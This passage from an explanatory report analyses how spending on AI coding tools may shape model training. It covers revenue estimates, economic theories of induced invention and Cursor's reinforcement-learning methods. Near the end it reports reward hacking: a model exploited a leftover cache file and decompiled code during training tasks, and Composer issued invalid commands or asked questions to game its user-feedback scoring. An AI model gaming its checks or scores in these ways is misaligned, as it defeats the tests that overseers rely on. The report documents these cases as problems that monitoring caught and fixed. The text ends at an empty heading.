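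The gap between the two companies fits what their customers pay for, but both surveys predate the rapid growth of coding agents in 2026. The ChatGPT study also left out business and API customers, among whom programmers are more common. Huxiu reports that Anthropic has since begun to study Claude Code and Cowork together to see how agents spread from software into office work. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Code users used it for about 20 hours a week on average.

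Those long hours are one reason coding's share of conversations can differ widely from its share of revenue. Suppose a company's staff make 100 requests in a day. Ninety-six are chat questions that cost two cents each, and four are coding agent sessions that cost $20 each. Coding accounts for 4 percent of the requests and 98 percent of the bill. The effect is weaker for ChatGPT's consumer subscribers, who pay a fixed fee, but most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use.

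Token counts account for conversation length but not for differences in price between models. Routing services, which let developers use models from many companies through one account, publish these counts. Vercel, a platform for building websites and applications, found that open models, which anyone can download and run, processed more than half of its text traffic in August 2026. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

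Data from the service OpenRouter show a similar mismatch. In the week to 18 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-priced OpenAI model, ranked third by tokens processed and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, according to Sacra. OpenRouter warns that token volume doesn't translate directly into spending. Its customers and Vercel's are also mostly developers, so their usage is a poor guide to that of hospitals or insurers.

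### The $34 billion estimate

*Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, November 2026) takes its figure for the whole market from *State of Enterprise AI*, an annual report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo surveyed nearly 400 people who oversee AI spending at American companies and combined their answers with its own estimates of what vendors sell.

Menlo is also one of Anthropic's largest backers, which it discloses in the report. It has invested $1 billion in the company, and an unnamed source valued the stake at $14 billion in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investor Menlo Turns 50 and Raises $3 Billion* (2026). The two also run a $100 million start-up fund together. Menlo therefore profits if investors believe that companies spend heavily on coding tools and that Anthropic leads the market. Its estimate could still be right, but outsiders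 can't check most of the vendor figures behind it.

According to Menlo, companies spent $77.3 billion on AI applications in 2026, 44 percent of it on coding and 32 percent on chatbots for employees. Claude Code and Codex together received $24 billion of the coding money, and independent companies such as Cursor and Cognition received $10.1 billion.

These amounts raise two problems. The first is that Claude Code, Codex and the independents already account for the full $34 billion, which leaves nothing for Microsoft's GitHub Copilot unless Menlo counts it among the independents or under another heading.

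The other is the period that the $24 billion covers. TickerTrends' August run-rates for Claude Code and Codex, $15.1 billion and $8.8 billion, also add up to about $24 billion. Both products were far smaller at the start of the year, so their sales over 2026 could reach that total only if they grew much further in the autumn. Menlo may have estimated a run-rate, or it may believe the products are larger than TickerTrends does. Without knowing which, dividing Menlo's $34 billion by a year's recognised revenue could be misleading.

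Growth since 2025 is also easy to misread. Menlo Ventures (2025) listed $7.3 billion for "coding and developer tools" in the press release for its previous edition. SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?*, drawing on the same edition, gives $4 billion for coding, or 55 percent of what company departments spent on AI. Since $4 billion is 55 percent of $7.3 billion, the press release seems to have labeled all departmental AI spending as coding. The 2026 report gives 7.7-fold growth in coding, which implies a starting point of $4.4 billion. Measured from the press release's $7.3 billion, growth would appear to be less than fivefold.

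Coding's lead over other uses depends on what it is compared with. *Where Enterprises Are Actually Adopting AI*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), calls coding the dominant business use "by nearly an order of magnitude". In Menlo's figures for 2025, spending on coding was between five and six times the $730 million spent on IT operations, the next-largest department. In its figures for 2026, spending on coding is only about a third larger than spending on chatbots, which employees use for many tasks, including emails and spreadsheets. Some of that chatbot spending must also be for coding.

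Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 technology chiefs at large companies and found that OpenAI received about 56 percent of their spending on models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The 2025 edition of Menlo's survey gave Anthropic 40 percent of API spending and OpenAI 27 percent. In each survey, the top company was one the investor partly owns. The surveys covered different firms and different kinds of spending, so both results could be accurate. Both surveys put Anthropic ahead for software development, and GitHub Copilot was the most widely used coding product among the technology chiefs Andreessen Horowitz surveyed.

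Coding's share of the AI market depends heavily on which estimate of the market is used. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares three estimates for 2025: Menlo's $37 billion for American companies' spending on generative AI, the research firm IDC's $307 billion for "AI solutions", and its competitor Gartner's $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. Menlo's $4 billion for coding is 11 percent of the first, 1.3 percent of the second and 0.3 percent of the third. Dubach argues that each estimate is correct for what it covers. The revenue of the companies that train models is a better denominator than any of these for assessing the claim that customers steer training.

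### Counting the same dollar twice

Suppose a developer pays Cursor $20 a month and Cursor pays Anthropic $12 for the tokens she uses (both amounts are invented). Adding the two companies' revenue gives $32, though she spent only $20.

Menlo avoids double counting in its coding figure if it counts only what final buyers pay. But adding Anthropic's API sales to the $34 billion would count some money twice, because part of what companies pay Cursor will appear in both.

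The $12 counts toward Anthropic's share of revenue from software work. Menlo's figure for independent toolmakers allows a rough estimate of what such purchases add. If those companies spent half of their $10.1 billion on models, and half of that went to Anthropic, they would pay it about $2.5 billion a year, or 4 percent of a $65 billion run-rate. That would raise the 22 percent floor to about 26 percent. Most of any remaining software revenue would then have to come from GitHub Copilot and from companies that use the API for their own engineering.

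Sales through cloud providers, which Anthropic books at the full price, distort the share less. These sales made up 48 percent of its revenue between January and September 2026, according to ITPro. If the providers kept 16 cents of each dollar, as Amazon and Google did in 2025, counting only what Anthropic kept would reduce its revenue by about 8 percent, and the July run-rate would fall from $65 billion to $60 billion. Even if Anthropic sold all of Claude Code directly, so that none of the reduction fell on that product, Claude Code's share would rise only from 22 to 24 percent.

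Some of Anthropic's revenue may not reflect ordinary demand. The company estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says this probably includes AI developers that trained their own models on Claude's answers. Such a developer might buy millions of coding answers as training data, with no use for the software itself.

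### A few large customers

About 11,900 of Anthropic's roughly 40 million customers each paid at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together they supplied 74 percent of that year's revenue, according to Sacra. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reported that about 250 of them paid at least $10 million each.

The five largest customers paid about $8.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, an average of $1.7 billion each. Their share of revenue may be falling. Sacra puts it at 21 percent in the third quarter, compared with about 25 percent for the full nine months. If the top five were the same companies throughout, they supplied about 29 percent in the first half of the year.

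The payments company Ramp found that 43.8 percent of businesses in its data paid Anthropic in September 2026 and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, according to Big Technology. In those percentages, a firm with one subscription counts the same as a firm that spends a billion dollars. Hindustan Times names Meta and Microsoft among the customers that have spent billions on Anthropic's technology. Both employ many thousands of programmers.

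Spending is also concentrated within such companies. An Anthropic investor told Hindustan Times that revenue from agents follows an "extreme power law", in which a few customers spend far more than the rest and a few users within each customer do most of the spending. The newspaper adds that these heavy users are nearly always software engineers. If that is right, software's share of Anthropic's revenue is well above Claude Code's 22 percent, because the largest API customers are also paying mainly for engineering. However, the investor is unnamed, and the remark covers only revenue from agents, so it doesn't show how much of Anthropic's other revenue comes from people who don't work with code.

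## What does economics say about demand and the direction of invention?

Outside estimates suggest that Anthropic earns a fifth or more of its revenue from software work, which gives it a clear motive to train its models for programming. But it might have trained them the same way for quite different customers. Economists have faced the same problem when studying railways, medicines and air conditioners. Their two rival explanations are demand pull, the claim that invention goes where buyers will pay for it, and technology push, the claim that it goes where science and engineering make progress easiest.

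Demand and invention are hard to separate because a large market can result from invention as well as cause it. People buy more of a product once it works well.

### Wages, energy prices and patents

John Hicks, a British economist, gave an early version of demand pull in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). He argued that when labour becomes expensive relative to machinery, employers have more reason to look for labour-saving methods. He called the resulting inventions "induced".

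Energy prices seem to have a similar effect. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) cites research by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins on air conditioners sold by the American retailer Sears. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical unit became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. Between 1980 and 1990, its cost barely changed but its efficiency rose sharply, which the researchers attributed to higher energy prices.

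The American economist Jacob Schmookler focused on the size of the market for an invention, whereas Hicks had focused on the cost of what producers use. In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), Schmookler counted American patents on production equipment by the industry that would use it. A patent on a better railway brake counted toward railways, no matter who had invented it. He then compared the counts with each industry's investment in new equipment.

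*Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) reports that investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the variation in patents among as many as 23 industries between 1936 and 1950. An industry that invested twice as much had about twice as many patents.

Schmookler also sorted patents by the industry the inventors worked in. An industry's sales then accounted for only about 43 percent of the variation in patents, because chemical and electronics companies produced far more patents per dollar of sales than others. He concluded that these companies had more knowledge to draw on but applied it where there was demand. For example, a chemist who understands coatings can work on railway carriages or sugar mills, and Schmookler expected her employer to choose the larger market.

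Schmookler studied only a few, rather old-fashioned industries, so Scherer repeated the analysis with 15,112 patents that 443 large American corporations received in 1976 and 1977. Four students, most trained in chemistry or engineering, read every patent and recorded where the invention came from and who would use it. In Scherer's data, investment accounted for 54 percent of the variation in equipment patents. When Scherer compared proportional changes, an industry with twice the investment had only about 60 percent more patents. The buying industry's purchases accounted for just 15 percent of the variation in patents on industrial materials.

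Technical opportunity also mattered greatly in the same data. The inventing industry's sales alone accounted for 24 percent of the variation in its number of patents. That share rose to 81 percent when Scherer sorted industries into seven groups, partly by how rich he judged their technical knowledge to be, and let the link between sales and patents differ among the groups. An extra dollar of sales in electronics was associated with about eight times as many patents as an extra dollar in mechanical industries. Scherer chose the groups before running the analysis, so he couldn't have picked them to fit the result.

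Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) had made a broader attack on demand pull in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*. They reviewed studies of individual firms that had declared market demand the dominant influence on innovation, and objected that these studies confused demand with need. In economics, demand is the quantity buyers will purchase at each price, whereas need isn't limited by what people will pay for. People needed a treatment for bacterial infections for thousands of years before penicillin, so the need can't explain why the drug arrived in the twentieth century. Almost any successful product meets some need, so a study that counts this as evidence of demand pull will find demand pull in almost every case.

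They also objected that the studies neglected technical opportunity, meaning what inventors can make and at what cost. The first criticism applies less to Schmookler because he measured actual spending. But his figures can't rule out reverse causation, in which better equipment led industries to invest more.

### Acemoglu's model of directed technical change

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) combines demand and opportunity in one model. The economy has two sectors, each with its own workers and machines. Companies spend money on research to invent machines for either sector, and whoever invents a machine holds the patent and earns the profit from selling it.

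The profit depends on how many machines producers buy. In the version that Acemoglu (2024) teaches in *14.452 Economic Growth*, producers buy more machines per worker when their own product sells for a higher price, and more in total when they have more workers. The value of an invention for sector 1, relative to one for sector 2, is

V₁ / V₂ = (p₁ / p₂)^(1/β) × (L₁ / L₂)

Here V is the value today of all future profit from an invention, p is the price of the sector's product, and L is the number of workers who use its machines. β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much workers contribute to output relative to machines.

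The price effect makes inventions more valuable in the sector with the more expensive product, which is usually the one short of workers, while the market-size effect makes them more valuable in the sector with more workers to use them.

These effects work against each other, because a sector with more workers produces more, which makes its product cheaper. For example, if β is one half and sector 1 has twice as many workers as sector 2 but its product is 20 percent cheaper, an invention in sector 1 is worth 0.8² × 2 = 1.28 times as much as one in sector 2. If the product is 40 percent cheaper, the invention is worth only 0.6² × 2 = 0.72 times as much, and researchers would do better to work on sector 2.

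How far the price falls depends on how easily one kind of worker, and what they produce, can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, buyers switch readily to the cheaper product, so its price falls only a little and the market-size effect dominates. When σ is below 1, the products are more like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are nearly worthless without right ones. The price effect then dominates, and inventors turn to the scarce sector. When σ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel.

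Acemoglu also proves that, even when σ is below 1, having more workers in a sector leads to inventions that raise the relative value of those workers' output. In the shoe example, better machines for making right shoes give the surplus left shoes a use.

He uses the model to explain why new technology has favoured different workers at different times. In the nineteenth century, machines that made interchangeable parts displaced skilled artisans while the number of unskilled workers was growing fast. In the twentieth century, the supply of skilled workers grew and new technology raised the demand for them.

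Technology push enters through the cost of research. In the long run, the ratio of inventions in the two sectors is

N₁ / N₂ = η^σ × γ^ε × (L₁ / L₂)^(σ−1)

N is the number of machine types each sector has. η is the ease of progress in sector 1 relative to sector 2, measured in new machines per dollar of research. γ reflects the weight of sector 1's product in the economy, and ε is the elasticity of substitution between the two products. If σ is 2, doubling the relative number of workers doubles the relative number of inventions, and doubling the relative ease of progress quadruples it. A lopsided pattern of invention could therefore result from differences in either the number of workers or the ease of progress.

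In a further version of the model, past inventions in a sector make the next ones there cheaper. A burst of demand can then have a lasting effect, because the sector it favoured has become the easier one to improve. An economist studying that sector later would find that progress there was easy and might credit technology push rather than the earlier demand.

### Separating demand from opportunity in drug markets

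To show that demand affects invention, a researcher needs a change in the market that is unrelated to how easy the science is. Acemoglu and Linn found one in the ageing of the American population. The large generation born after the Second World War was mostly under 30 in the 1970s and between 30 and 60 in the 1980s and 1990s. As it aged, the market for drugs that young people use shrank and the market for those that middle-aged people use grew, and no laboratory discovery had caused either change.

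They divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and estimated the share of income each age group spent on each category, using a survey of about 28,000 people a year. They held these shares fixed and let only the income of each age group change. Suppose young people spend 1 percent of their income on a category and middle-aged people spend 3 percent. If the total income of the young falls from $40 billion to $30 billion and that of the middle-aged rises from $40 billion to $50 billion, the category's potential market grows from $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion. Because the spending shares are fixed, even a very good new drug can't affect this number.

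They then compared the size of potential markets with the number of new drugs that American regulators approved between 1970 and 2000. A 1 percent larger potential market was associated with about 3.8 percent more new non-generic drugs, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 6.1 percent. For drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States, the increase was about 3.5 percent.

Between 1980 and 2000, actual use of drugs in a category rose by about 4 percent for each 1 percent rise in the category's potential market. The number of new drugs therefore grew roughly in proportion to actual use, which makes the strong response to potential market size less surprising.

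The finding held up when Acemoglu and Linn allowed for public research funding in each category, and when they used the combined population of the United States, western Europe and Japan. But when they gave small drug categories the same weight as large ones, the estimate for new drugs fell to 1.8 percent, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The same happened when they dropped antibiotics. The study is good evidence that demand steers drug development, but the size of the effect depends partly on a few categories.

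The estimates also concern the mix of drugs more than their total number. When the analysis did not remove changes common to all drug categories, a 1 percent larger market was associated with only 0.2 percent more new drugs. Other changes over those decades could explain part of the drop in the estimate, but Acemoglu and Linn take it as a sign that research can shift between diseases much more easily than the industry's total research can grow.

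Another approach is to study changes in government policy. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examines three that made vaccines more profitable. A 1986 measure created funds to protect the makers of certain vaccines against lawsuits. In 1991 American health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began to cover flu vaccination. Clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases rose to about two and a half times their previous level.

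Finkelstein's earlier working paper, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, estimated that an extra dollar of yearly revenue from a vaccine was associated with 5 to 6 cents of extra investment in developing it. But the increase appeared only in clinical trials, where companies test a vaccine that already exists. She found no increase in patents or in earlier laboratory work.

Medicare enlarged the market for prescription drugs when it began covering them in 2006. In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) found that this had no detectable causal effect on biomedical research over the following decade. Customers may therefore influence which existing ideas companies turn into products much more than which new ideas scientists pursue.

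A market can grow even when prices fall. China's national insurer has negotiated steep price cuts for new drugs and in return covered many more patients. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, compared trials of new drugs with trials of vaccines, which the policy didn't affect, and found that the policy added 0.56 trials per disease per year. The additional patients evidently outweighed the lower prices.

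### When one industry pays for a technology that others use

A drug usually treats one disease, so its benefits go mostly to the people who buy it, but some technologies spread much more widely. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) call inventions such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor (the material in computer chips) "general purpose technologies". Many industries use these technologies, which have a lot of room to improve, and each improvement makes those industries' own research more productive.

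The last property creates a feedback loop. A better chip gives a car maker new things to try, such as electronic fuel injection. If these succeed, the car maker buys more chips, and the chip maker has more reason to improve them. But each company counts only its own profit when deciding how much to invest. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that both sides innovate "too little, too late" if they deal with each other only through ordinary sales.

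Suppose an improvement would cost a technology's maker $10 million and be worth $4 million to each of five industries. The total benefit is $20 million, but if the maker can collect only 40 percent of it, it would earn $8 million and so doesn't go ahead. If one of the five industries instead values the improvement at $12 million, the total benefit rises to $28 million. The maker can then collect $11.2 million, so the project is profitable, and the other four industries get an improvement that their own spending would not have brought about.

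An eager early buyer can thus decide both when and how a technology improves. In the early 1960s the American military and space programmes bought most of the first integrated circuits, which put several electronic components on one chip. They wanted small, light, reliable parts and would pay a great deal for them. Makers of office computers and radios later bought circuits much more cheaply from factories that had gained experience making them for missiles and spacecraft.

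The progress looked like technology push to these later buyers because they had paid for none of the early work. But what the early buyer wants may not suit the others. If the $12 million industry had wanted a chip that could survive a rocket launch, the other four might have gained far less than $4 million each.

### Dividing a training budget

A hypothetical example shows why demand pull and technology push can look identical to an outside observer. An AI developer has $100 million to spend on training and divides it between code and other office work to maximize revenue.

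Training has diminishing returns. Skill in each kind of work, measured in points on some test, equals the square root of the millions of dollars spent on training for it, so $25 million buys 5 points and $100 million buys 10. Each point brings in $20 million of sales.

Both kinds of work pay equally well at first, so the developer spends $50 million on each and reaches about 7.1 points in both. Another million dollars spent on either would then bring in about $1.4 million in sales.

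Now the number of customers for code doubles, so a point of coding skill brings in $40 million. With the old split, another million spent on code would bring in $2.8 million, twice what it would earn on office work. The developer therefore moves money to code until the next million would again earn the same on either, about $2.2 million. It then spends $80 million on code and $20 million on office work.

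Suppose instead that the number of customers stays the same but researchers find a better way to train for code, so each dollar spent on it buys twice as many points. A point still brings in $20 million. Another million spent on code again brings in twice as much as another million spent on office work, and the developer again moves to spending $80 million on code and $20 million on office work.

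| | At the start | Twice as many code customers | Progress in code twice as easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on code | $50 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| Spending on other office work | $50 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Revenue from code | $141 million | $358 million | $358 million |
| Coding skill | 7.1 points | 8.9 points | 17.9 points |
| Office skill | 7.1 points | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |

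The match is exact because the developer cares only about market size multiplied by ease:

spending on code / spending on office work = (market × ease for code / market × ease for office work)²

Acemoglu and Linn's model of drug research has the same feature. When interest rates are close to zero, the number of new drugs is proportional to market size multiplied by research productivity, so they needed a change that affected only one of the two.

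The size of the shift depends on how quickly returns to spending diminish. If skill grew with the fifth root of spending, so that extra money added little skill, doubling either the market or the ease of progress would raise code's share of the budget to only about 70 percent.

Spending on code can also rise because the total budget grows. If sales of all kinds doubled and the developer could afford $200 million of training, it would spend $100 million on each kind of work. That is more for code than in either column of the table, but customers would not have steered training toward code. Evidence that they did therefore has to compare spending on code with spending on everything else.

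In this example, the skill gained per dollar can separate the two explanations, which neither budgets nor revenue can do. When code customers double, the developer spends more on code training and returns diminish, so each million dollars buys 0.11 points on average, down from 0.14. When progress gets easier, each million buys 0.22 points. To make this comparison, a researcher would need the company's true spending, which few AI companies publish, and a test that measures skill on a consistent scale.

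Sales of an old model are easier to observe. If the market for code has grown, a model that nobody has improved should sell better than before at the same price. If training has become easier instead, the old model should sell no better, and probably worse once a stronger one is available. This test can mislead if customers have bought better software to use with the model.

A developer that moved its budget to code before it had any coding revenue might have been responding to technical opportunity or to customers it expected, so the timing alone doesn't show which. Acemoglu and Linn found some signs that drug companies anticipate demand. Approvals of drugs with new active ingredients tended to track the size the market would reach five years later. Since a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, the companies must have started work long before the patients reached the relevant age.

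The clearest evidence would come from an outside change that affects only demand or only the ease of training. If a government banned its contractors from using AI-written code, demand would fall while training stayed just as easy. Under demand pull, the developer would then shift its budget toward office work. If a university published a better training method for code and the number of customers stayed the same, a shift toward code would be technology push.

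Without such an event, comparing developers with different customers helps only if the developers know the same techniques and got their customers for reasons other than skill at code. Programmers will choose the developer whose model already codes best, and that developer may have had a large coding budget before it had those customers.

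## How does customer spending become better coding models?

A programmer who pays for a coding assistant helps fund the computing power and practice tasks used to train the next version, and her reactions to its suggestions can become training data. Because she can choose between rival products, companies also have a reason to compete on published test scores. Companies have described many of these methods in technical detail but rarely publish how they divide their budgets among them.

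### Computing power

Computing power is the largest expense. In the research organisation Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development at about $19 billion in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. That is more than half of the $35 billion OpenAI expects to receive from customers this year. OpenAI also has to pay for the computers that serve those customers, so investors probably cover part of the research bill. Coding sales can help attract that investment by giving investors a reason to expect more revenue.

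Extra computing power doesn't necessarily improve coding more than other skills. An AI developer can use it for pre-training, which improves most skills, or for reinforcement learning with programming tasks. An outsider who knows only the total amount of computing power can't tell how the developer used it.

Cursor trains its Composer models for use in its own editor. They are a simpler case because nearly all of their training concerns software. Cursor wrote in April 2026 that the second version, Composer 1.5, used more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the first, and that each increase in computing had produced a noticeably more capable model.

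### From a bug report to a training signal

Suppose the online shop's programmers have fixed the bug that applied a discount code twice and written tests to catch it if it returns. Someone who builds training tasks can turn that fix into practice for a model. She packs the project as it stood just before the fix into a container, an isolated copy of the software with everything it needs to run. The bug report becomes the model's instruction. She hides the new tests until the model has finished, so it can't write code that passes them without fixing the bug.

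These tasks use two kinds of tests. Some fail before the repair and should pass afterwards, such as one that reloads the checkout page and expects a single discount. Others already pass and should keep passing, such as the tests for the refund page. The builder also has to remove later entries from the project's stored history, because a model might look up the real repair there, as one did in a case Barber and Denain cite.

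The training program now gives the model the same bug several times, each time in a fresh container. In Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model works as a coding agent and can also search the web. The model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. One might add a check to the function that applies discounts, while another might fix the discount but break refunds. After each attempt, a grading program runs the hidden tests. In the simplest version, it scores the attempt 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

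A score of 1 means little if the bug is so easy that every attempt earns it. The training program therefore subtracts the average score of all attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The program then adjusts the model's numbers:

change to the model ∝ sum over all attempts of (score − group average) × (direction that makes the attempt more probable)

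Training makes the tokens in the two working repairs more likely and those in the six failures slightly less likely. Over many thousands of tasks, these small changes add up to better habits, such as checking the refund page before declaring the job done.

Some versions of this method also divide each result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's scores vary. Cursor leaves that step out. The table uses invented scores for three groups of eight attempts to show why.

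| Group of eight attempts | Scores | Score minus average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pass and six fail | 1 or 0 | +0.75 or −0.25 | +1.73 or −0.58 |
| All pass, but four have slightly untidy code | 1.00 or 0.98 | +0.01 or −0.01 | +1 or −1 |
| All fail | 0 | 0 | undefined, so no change |

With the division, a trivial difference in tidiness would change the model about as much as the difference between a working repair and a broken one.

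As the last row shows, the model learns nothing from comparing attempts that all get the same score, so task builders have to avoid tasks that are too hard or too easy for it. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a model to pass a new task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. At 2 percent, a group of eight attempts has only a 15 percent chance of including a success, but a group of 64 has a 73 percent chance. Once a model passes a task about 70 percent of the time, its developer might replace the task with a harder one. A developer therefore needs a steady supply of new tasks as its model improves.

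A single score also doesn't show which steps in a long attempt were mistakes. If the model tried to use a tool that doesn't exist, recovered, and finished with a working repair, training would reinforce the mistake along with everything else. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes a remedy. The training program inserts a hint at the faulty step, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates which tokens the model would choose with the hint. It then adjusts the model to favour those tokens without the hint.

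Some of what customers want goes directly into the score. Composer 2 gained or lost points for coding style, the clarity of its messages and habits such as leaving a to-do list unfinished. Cursor also deducted points for effort, because users dislike waiting for a simple change and tokens cost money:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q))

Here x is a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q control the shape of the curve. If k is 1 and q is 2 (invented values), the penalty simplifies to x / (1 + x). The first unit of effort adds 0.5 to the penalty, and the tenth adds less than 0.01. Training with this penalty encourages quick answers to easy requests without discouraging long work on hard ones.

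Researchers disagree about how much new ability reinforcement learning creates. It may only make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. To test this, Cursor measured Composer 2's average success rate and the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. Both rose during training, which suggests that the model learned to solve some problems it had previously failed on every attempt.

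### The market for training tasks

Dozens of people may have to write, check and repair tasks before a model can practise on them, and a growing industry sells that work to AI developers. Barber and Denain heard from 18 people at start-ups and AI developers. Most of the prices they were given for a single task were between $200 and $2,000, though a complex software task occasionally cost $20,000. A copy of a website for a model to practise on cost about $20,000, and one interviewee put the price of a faithful replica of Slack, the office chat program, at around $300,000. Contracts often ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a quarter, and sole use of a task cost four to five times as much as shared use.

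The computing needed to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task. The amount depends on how many attempts the developer runs and how long they are. At a hypothetical $1 per attempt, five training runs of 64 attempts each would cost only $320. At either price, a badly made task wastes computing power as well as the money spent on the task.

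The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain repeat the report, but a discussion is weak evidence of what Anthropic later spent. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks.

*RL Environments for Agentic AI*, from the venture capital firm Wing VC, gives a far lower estimate. It says Anthropic was probably spending tens of millions of dollars a year with outside companies on coding and computer-use environments, under contracts signed in 2025 that were growing quickly. The two figures could both be right, because the larger one is a projection for a year ahead and may include other subjects and Anthropic's own staff. But they differ by a factor of at least ten, so the range for Anthropic's actual spending is wide.

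Neither figure separates code from other work. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that mathematics and code came first and had the most tasks, and that code was still a major source of demand. They saw especially strong growth in office work, such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records. Code's share of the money could therefore be falling while the amount spent on it rises. To use invented numbers, if a developer increased its budget from $100 million to $600 million and its spending on code from $80 million to $300 million, code's share would drop from 80 to 50 percent.

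Purchases also don't include the tasks that developers make themselves. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, writes that developers outsource much of the work on computer-use environments because copying websites is slow, routine programming. They can automate more of this work for coding tasks. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic (software-generated) tasks as Composer 2. In one method, an agent deletes a feature from a working project, such as gift cards from the online shop, and leaves the rest running. The model being trained has to rebuild the feature, and its result is scored with the original gift-card tests. A developer with a large collection of well-tested software can produce many tasks this way without hiring someone to write each one.

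Automated tasks often contain shortcuts, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for finding them, a problem researchers call reward hacking. In one of Cursor's tasks, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a piece of software it needed. Cursor caught both with monitoring agents. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, and one said it took "many many iterations" to achieve.

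### Learning from users

An ordinary training task can imitate a programmer's computer quite well, but not the programmer using it. Cursor can observe real programmers because they write their code in its editor.

It began with Tab, its completion tool. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor recorded which suggestions people accepted. A tool that suggests too much is distracting, so the model had to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of the scoring system, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for making a suggestion is

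0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance is worth +0.15 points on average, while one with a 10 percent chance is worth −0.15. The best policy is to make a suggestion only when the chance is above 25 percent. GitHub Copilot had handled the same problem with a separate filter. According to a 2022 analysis by an outside programmer, cited by Jain, the filter used 11 pieces of information to score each suggestion and hid those that scored below 15 percent.

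Reinforcement learning of this kind works best on data from the current version of the model. Cursor therefore released a new version to users, collected their reactions and began the next training step within two hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the 28 percent is a relative increase, users accepted only about 1 percent more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so they got about as much help as before with fewer interruptions.

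Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into scores, updates the model, tests it and releases it. In a trial comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the agent's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3 percent sooner. These gains are modest, but a company that can release several updates a day may be able to accumulate them.

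Composer also found ways to exploit users' reactions. Cursor at first discarded any attempt containing an invalid command. Discarded attempts couldn't lower the model's score, so it learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because the scoring didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the scoring in both cases.

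Keeping an edit is also an imperfect sign that it works. A programmer may keep a discount check that fails only in rare cases, and METR's first trial found that experienced developers misjudged whether AI had saved them time. Hidden tests measure correctness better, but users' reactions reveal preferences that tests miss. Feedback will become scarcer as agents work for hours before anyone looks at the result. Jackson and colleagues still expect it to be clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

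GitHub uses a slower cycle for Copilot's edit suggestions. It trains dozens of candidate models a month, partly to fix problems that developers report. Each candidate must pass offline tests and a trial by GitHub's staff before GitHub compares it with the existing model in live use.

### What customers let Cursor use

Cursor's right to train on a customer's work depends largely on whether the customer has turned on Privacy Mode. Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, as of June 2026, Cursor would not train on customer data when the mode was on. Its agreements also barred outside model providers from storing or training on that data, although providers could keep material that triggered their abuse detectors, and some models had different terms. With the mode off, Cursor could store code, prompts and editing actions and use them to "train our models". For accounts created on or after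 15 October 2025, it could also send prompts and limited usage data to the provider of any model the customer selected.

Companies with confidential code have the most reason to turn on Privacy Mode. They may also be Cursor's best customers, so the data Cursor can train on is probably a poor sample of its paid work. A bank might spend a million dollars on Cursor with Privacy Mode on and contribute nothing to training, while a student who turns it off contributes everything they type. This is an inference from Cursor's terms, since its descriptions of its training don't break the data down by customer.

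### How much better did Composer get?

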